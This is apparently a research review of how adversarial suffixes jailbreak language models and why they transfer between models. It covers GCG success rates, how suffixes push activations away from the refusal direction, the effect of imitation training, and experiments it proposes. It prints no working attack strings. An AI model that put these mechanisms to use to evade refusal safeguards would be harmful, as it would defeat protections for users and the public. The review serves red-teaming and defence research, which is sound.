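Circuit tracing follows the connections between features from one layer to the next, so it could show how a string comes to activate a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared these connections in Llama-2-7B for 30 pairs of harmless and adversarial prompts. All the adversarial prompts were handwritten, and only four succeeded.

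Success was correlated with changes in the strength of the main paths through the network (0.46), but not significantly with the number of features that disappeared or emerged. Only four attempts succeeded, so even the significant correlation is tentative. The two prompts in a pair were also often about different subjects, which would change the paths whether or not the attempt succeeded.

To test whether the features played a causal role, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three that had increased most in each of the four successful cases. The model did not go back to refusing in any of them. They suggest that the effect is spread over many features, but the ones they chose may instead have been irrelevant. The result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that targeted interventions improve robustness.

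The traced features also gave an incomplete account of the model, so Wagle and colleagues had to add a correction for everything the features missed. The reconstructed model's predictions had an average KL divergence from the original's of 0.0014 with the correction and 46.96 without it. Much of the computation therefore lay in the correction, which has no interpretation.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the description of what the traced features do. Their system groups features with similar roles and uses a language model to write and test an explanation of each group. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found groups responsible for the harmful advice the model gave in response to one prompt, and the researchers could change the model's behaviour by adjusting these groups.

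An experimenter could use the same approach on strings optimised to produce harmless text, such as a sentence about the moon. Changing a single token makes most of these strings fail, which gives the experimenter an unusually good control. Any difference between the circuits of a working string and its failed copy would have to start at the changed token. The experimenter could then check whether the original token activates the same features in ordinary sentences. If it regularly does, the string probably uses something the model learned about that token. If it does so only beside the string's other tokens, the effect more likely comes from a combination that training never covered.

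## Why some strings work on other models

A string that depends on an unusual combination of tokens can work on a second model if that model responds to the combination the same way. To explain transfer between models, we first need to know how common it is, and published figures vary widely.

### How much transfer there is

Transfer became well known through a 2023 study in which Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two families of open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco. They added the suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and recorded how often five commercial models complied.

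| Model | No suffix | Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is the most lenient, because it counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. The paper's text gives slightly different totals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (87.9 and 53.6 per cent). Success also depended heavily on the target model. A single suffix worked on 79.6 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 but 24.2 per cent of those to GPT-4, and Claude 2 hardly ever complied.

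In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) later tested strings on 13 open models and found that transfer between them was inconsistent. Models tuned by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, were much harder to influence than models tuned only on example answers. These results are consistent with the figures for GPT-3.5, but they contradict the idea that a string that works on one chat model will probably work on another.

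More recent studies have measured transfer on larger collections of open models, but those models date from 2024 or earlier. We cannot infer from their results how often strings transfer to models released in 2025 or 2026.

### Transfer of harmless strings

A suffix may fail on a second model only because that model refuses more firmly, which complicates these comparisons. Strings that retrieve facts avoid this problem. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, used AutoPrompt to make five-token strings on 15 pretrained models. Each string was meant to retrieve one of 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's place of birth. The table shows the percentage of facts that each of six of these models completed correctly.

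| Model tested | Handwritten prompts | Strings made on the same model | Strings made on BERT-base | Strings made on BERT-base and T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 41.1 |
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 49.5 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| DistilBERT | 6.8 | 29.8 | 15.8 | 15.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.4 | 39.6 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.7 | 18.6 | 14.4 | 16.3 |
| T5-large | 28.2 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 44.5 |

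Strings usually lost accuracy on other models, and they lost more when the models were of different types. For instance, BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanks using the words on both sides, whereas GPT-2 only predicts what comes next. Even so, the strings from BERT-base did better than handwritten prompts on 12 of the 14 other models.

Some of this success may come from strings that don't convey the exact relation. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would be right 26.9 per cent of the time, so a string that only prompts the model to name a city, for example, could get many answers right.

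DistilBERT's results count against a simple version of the data explanation. DistilBERT has the same training corpus as BERT-base and learned partly by imitating it, but with BERT-base's strings it reached only 53 per cent of the accuracy it achieved with its own. RoBERTa-base, whose corpus is ten times as large, reached 82 per cent on the same measure. Sharing a corpus is evidently not enough for good transfer. However, DistilBERT also did very badly with handwritten prompts, so it may just be unusually sensitive to wording.

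Strings from larger models tended to lose more accuracy on other models, with a correlation of 0.6 between model size and the drop in accuracy. Rakotonirina and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. The trend also fits poorly with the Pythia results, where strings from large models worked very well on small ones.

### English words in the strings that transfer

The strings with the highest average accuracy across the 15 models came from a search that used two models. BERT-base proposed the tokens and T5-large chose among them. These strings averaged 29.5 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent for strings from BERT-base alone and 18.9 per cent for strings from T5-large alone. They also contained the most real English words:

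| Models used in the search | Average accuracy on 15 models | Real English words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and T5-large | 29.5% | 86.0% |
| BERT-base | 26.9% | 81.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.9% | 68.8% |
| T5-large | 18.9% | 71.9% |

This is some of the best evidence that readable words help strings transfer. A plausible reason is that a common English word occurs in every large corpus of English text and usually has similar associations in each. A word fragment is less dependable because it may be a single token in one model's vocabulary, while another model may split the same letters into tokens that the search never tested.

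However, the comparison covers only four sets of strings, and the models' vocabularies may account for part of the result. BERT-base chose candidates from its own vocabulary, which may contain more whole words than the others. But a difference in vocabulary would not explain why adding T5-large raised the share of real words from 81.7 to 86.0 per cent, since BERT-base still proposed the tokens.

The recognisable words in these strings may also be a by-product of transfer rather than its cause. A search for a string that works on two models discards tokens that affect only one of them, and those tokens are more likely to be odd fragments. Zou and colleagues report, as an anecdotal observation, that strings optimised on several models and requests tended to have more recognisable structure.

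Using two models did not always help. Strings that T5-large proposed and GPT-2 medium chose averaged 16.0 per cent, less than strings from either model alone. If a second model merely removed the first model's peculiarities, we would expect an improvement here too.

Leftover readable words probably also contribute to the transfer of the evil twins and of Duan and colleagues' garbled texts.

### Which suffixes work on new requests

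Ball and colleagues studied transfer in the most detail. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* covers four chat models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers ran GCG with 100 random seeds for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model.

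They first tested whether suffixes transfer mainly between requests with similar meanings. Similarity was a statistically significant predictor of success on all four models, but it explained at most 4.8 per cent of the variance when they measured it from the model's own activations, and at most 0.6 per cent when they used a separate model of sentence meaning. Once the analysis allowed for differences between individual suffixes and requests, the full analysis explained between 61 and 79 per cent. Some suffixes failed on their original request but worked on others.

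Ball and colleagues then measured what each suffix did to the activations. Let r be the refusal direction, h the activations after the request alone, and h_s the activations after the request with the suffix. The suffix push is

h · r − h_s · r,

which is large if the suffix moves the activations away from refusal. The orthogonal shift is the length of the part of h_s − h that lies at right angles to r. For example, if r is (1, 0) and the suffix moves the activations from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4. A third measure, refusal connectivity, is h · r, the strength of the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.

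The next table gives the coefficients from their logistic regressions. Each is the change in the log-odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation. The first two columns of numbers come from separate analyses of each measure, and the other three from a joint analysis. A dagger marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Source and target of the suffixes | Push, separate | Orthogonal shift, separate | Push, joint | Orthogonal shift, joint | Refusal connectivity, joint |
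|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.59 | 1.44 | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 |
| Vicuna | 2.87 | 0.08 | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 |
| Llama 2 | 3.56 | 2.54 | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.18† |
| Llama 3.2 to Qwen | – | – | 1.34 | 0.53 | −1.26 |
| Qwen to Llama 3.2 | – | – | −0.99† | 1.59† | −1.64† |

A coefficient of 2.59 means that each one-standard-deviation increase in a suffix's push multiplies its odds of success by about 13. If a suffix with an average push worked on 5 per cent of requests, one with a push one standard deviation higher would work on about 41 per cent. In the joint analysis, the three measures and their interactions explained 19 to 69 per cent of the variance within the four models, far more than similarity between requests did.

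The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. Its coefficients are all positive when it is analysed separately, but two become negative in the joint analysis. This could happen if suffixes that change the activations a lot tend to change them in every direction. The orthogonal shift would then predict success mainly because it accompanies a large push. The orthogonal shift is also only a length, so two suffixes can have the same value while moving the activations in completely different directions.

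How strongly a suffix pushes a model away from refusal predicts its success well, but doesn't explain transfer by itself, because a successful suffix will usually weaken the refusal direction whatever makes it work. To explain transfer, we would also need to know why a suffix that pushes one model away from refusal does the same to another. It would be useful to test whether a suffix's push on its original model predicts its push on the second.

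### Llama 3.2 and Qwen

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was also much harder to influence with its own suffixes. Ball and colleagues describe it as the more aligned of the two models.

Transfer could work in only one direction because the two models need different amounts of push to stop refusing, even if the same fraction of the push carries over both ways. Suppose Qwen needs a push of 2 and Llama 3.2 needs 6. A search might then find suffixes that push Qwen by 3 and others that push Llama 3.2 by 7. If half of the push carries over, Llama 3.2's suffixes push Qwen by 3.5 and succeed, while Qwen's push Llama 3.2 by 1.5 and fail.

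High transfer can therefore mean that the target is weak rather than very similar to the source. Similarity alone cannot explain the asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. Model size does not explain it consistently either. Transfer was better from Llama 3.2, which has one billion parameters, to Qwen, which has three billion, than in the other direction. This is the reverse of the pattern with Pythia, where transfer was better from larger models to smaller ones.

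The regression for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 showed no significant effects. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes, which left little variation to explain. Its negative coefficient for push is therefore not evidence that pushing Llama 3.2 away from refusal makes it refuse more.

### Similar representations

*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggests that a model may process a garbled trigger as though it were meaningful text. As evidence, it reports that triggers lay close to their target text, and to other text with a similar meaning, in the model's embedding space. If triggers work this way, they should transfer to models that place them near the same text. The paper did not test this and left transfer as an open problem.

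Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured how similarly models represent text. They gave 10,000 harmless instructions to 20 chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of two models is

(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model).

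If two models have 50 of their 100 neighbours in common for every instruction, their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. The measure needs no harmful requests, so it does not directly compare how the models refuse.

They also tested all 20 models on 10,329 adversarial prompts, made by applying 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests. For each pair of models, they calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The predictions were always good for the most similar pairs, but only sometimes good for less similar pairs. High similarity may therefore be sufficient for good predictions, but it isn't necessary.

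These prompts use many strategies, including role-play and changes of language, so the result is not specifically about optimised strings. The same prompts can also be strongest on two models simply because some strategies work on almost any chat model.

The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the correlation strengthens with scale, but only six of their models are that large, giving 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Models from one family tend to share training data, vocabulary, architecture and tuning methods as well as representations, so the correlation cannot show which of these produces transfer.

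### Models that learn from other models' answers

Zou and colleagues gave a more specific explanation for why their suffixes worked on GPT-3.5. They had optimised the suffixes on Vicuna, which had learned to imitate GPT-3.5 through tuning on ChatGPT conversations. Research on image classifiers had already found that adversarial examples transfer better between a network and its imitator than between independent networks.

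They proposed testing this explanation by making similar imitators of other commercial models. They also report that suffixes made on Llama models tuned on Claude's answers succeeded more often, on average, against commercial models than suffixes from the other sources they compared. The explanation predicts that the improvement would be greatest on Claude, but an average over several targets doesn't show whether it was.

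Angell and colleagues tested imitation directly by training three "student" models on answers that a "teacher" from a different family had given to 52,000 harmless instructions. For harmful requests, the training data included only each student's own refusals, to keep it refusing such requests.

In one case, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. If the overlap were the same for every instruction, the models would share about 59 of the 100 neighbours, up from 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two cases. After training, prompts that were strong on the student succeeded more often on the teacher in all three cases.

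The researchers also ran GCG on the students before and after training, and the suffixes found after training transferred better to the teacher in every comparison. This is the strongest evidence for a cause of transfer between language models, because only the student changed, and in a known way.

Transfer may have increased because training changed the student's representations or because the student was tuned on data from the teacher, and the result does not separate these explanations. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, and the transfer curves did not follow it exactly. Angell and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because they measured similarity in only one layer.

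Training may also have made the students harder to influence. In that case, prompts that still counted as strong on the student would be more powerful than those that counted as strong before training, and would succeed more often on any target. To rule this out, an experimenter could train a second copy of the student on a third model's answers to the same instructions. If only the copy trained on the teacher's answers improved transfer to the teacher, the effect would depend on whose answers the student learned.

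### Interference between three features

Superposition offers an explanation of transfer that does not require the training text to contain the pattern in the string. A model with fewer dimensions than features has to give some features overlapping directions. Suppose that a tiny model has two dimensions and three features:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Sailing | (1, 0) |
| Computer code | (0, 1) |
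| Request for a poem | (0.6, 0.8) |

Suppose also that the model writes a poem whenever the dot product of its activations and the poem direction is more than 0.9. A request for a poem has activations of (0.6, 0.8) and gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Text about sailing gives 0.6 and computer code gives 0.8. Both overlap with the poem direction, but not enough to trigger a poem, so the model behaves correctly on all three kinds of text.

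Suppose a search finds a string that combines a sailing term with a fragment of code. Both features are fully active, so the activations are (1, 1) and the result is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The model writes a poem, and the signal is stronger than for an actual request for one.

If sailing terms and code never appeared together before a poem in the training text, no feature of the data links that combination to poems. The combination isn't a search artefact either, because it works through the directions in the model and a completely different algorithm could find it. The model learned each feature from real text, but the effect of combining the features comes from how the model stored them.

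A second model might store the request for a poem as (0.6, −0.8) and keep the other two directions unchanged. It would also handle ordinary text correctly, because sailing alone gives 0.6, code alone gives −0.8 and a request for a poem gives 1. But sailing and code together give only −0.2, so the string fails. Even if the two models had the same training data and behaved the same way on ordinary text, the string would transfer only if their directions overlapped in the same way.

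The training data influences which directions overlap, so a string that exploits interference could transfer to other models because of that data, even though its tokens never predicted the output in any text.

Stevinson and colleagues' evidence comes from synthetic networks and image classifiers, and Gorton and Lewis's comes from image classifiers. Gong, Lai and colleagues found recurring interference in language models, which makes this kind of transfer plausible but does not show that the strings GCG finds depend on that interference.

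A test on token strings could start with a string that produces a harmless output on one model. The experimenter would identify the features that its tokens activate, check that each feature contributes only slightly to the output, and calculate how much the same features overlap in a second model. If interference explains transfer, these overlaps should predict which strings work on the second model.

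### A shared distribution of suffixes

Transfer would be less surprising if suffixes from different model families shared an underlying structure. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) hypothesise that successful suffixes made on several model families are samples from a single distribution. They train a suffix generator on this premise but do not test it separately. All the suffixes in their training set came from GCG, so any shared structure could come from the algorithm as easily as from the models.

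An experimenter could separate these possibilities by training a classifier to identify which model a suffix came from, then repeating the test with suffixes from other algorithms. If the classifier could identify the algorithm but not the model, most of the shared structure would be a search artefact.

### Separating the causes

Shared data, similar geometry, shared tuning and weak targets often occur together in released models. Separating their effects would require training models that differ in only one respect. These models could be small, because the target outputs could be harmless sentences and only the comparison of tuning data would need models that can refuse. They should all use the same vocabulary at first, so that each string is split into the same tokens for every model.

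| Difference between the models | Likely meaning of a large fall in transfer |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Strings exploit accidents of one training run |
| Documents drawn from the same sources | Strings depend on particular documents |
| Sources of the documents | Strings depend on patterns specific to some kinds of text |
| Architecture | Strings depend on how the network processes tokens |
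| Tuning data | Strings depend on behaviour learned in tuning |

The first row is the baseline for the others. If strings rarely transfer between models that differ only in their starting weights, low transfer between models trained on different corpora is little evidence that the corpora matter. Each condition therefore needs several models with different starting weights.

The experimenter should optimise strings on each model and test them on all the others. For a string p and target sentence d, a suitable score is the gain in log P(d | p) over the average for random strings of the same length. This score detects partial transfer, which would be missed by checking only whether the model outputs the exact sentence. Some of the strings should come from a different search algorithm.

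Averages can help show whether a string works on another model because that model is a weak target or because the two models are connected. Suppose the average gain over all pairs is 4, strings from model A gain 5 on average, and other models' strings gain 3 on average on model B. We would expect A's strings to gain 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 on B. If they actually gain 7, the extra 3 is specific to the pair. Shared data or geometry should increase this extra amount, whereas if B is just a weak target, strings from every source will gain more on it.

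The effects of data and geometry are the hardest to separate, because changing the data also changes the geometry. Models that differ only in their starting weights could help, because their geometry can differ after training even though the corpus is the same. If strings transferred better between pairs with more similar geometry, shared data features could not be the whole explanation. If transfer was equally high for all these pairs but fell when the corpus changed, that would support the data explanation.

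Researchers have carried out parts of this experiment. Melamed and colleagues used Pythia models of different sizes, but size affects both a model's geometry and how well it learns. In image models, Nakkiran tested new starting weights, and Li and colleagues tested different training methods.

Several studies have varied the tuning of a single base model. Yamamura and Ganguli's suffixes lost much of their effect when one word in the tuning format changed. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the activations of a Llama 2 chat model could be used to predict, with about 75 per cent accuracy, which adversarial prompts would transfer to an unseen variant tuned from it. This suggests that some of what determines transfer survives further tuning. But the accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often prompts transferred. If 70 per cent failed, for example, always predicting failure would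 be 70 per cent accurate.

Further tuning can also be designed to disrupt suffixes. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *TrapSuffix* that light defensive tuning reduced the average success rate of suffix attacks to below 0.01 per cent. They designed the method mainly to mislead new searches on the adapted model, so this figure does not measure how well older suffixes transfer to it. An experimenter could measure that by testing suffixes that work on the original model against both the adapted model and a control given the same amount of ordinary tuning.

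OLMo and Pythia have similar vocabularies but different training corpora, so they also allow a rough test of whether pretraining data affects transfer. An experimenter could make strings on one Pythia model and compare how well they work on OLMo and on another Pythia model of similar size. Lower success on OLMo would be ambiguous because the architectures also differ, but strings that worked equally well on both could not depend on anything found only in Pythia's corpus.
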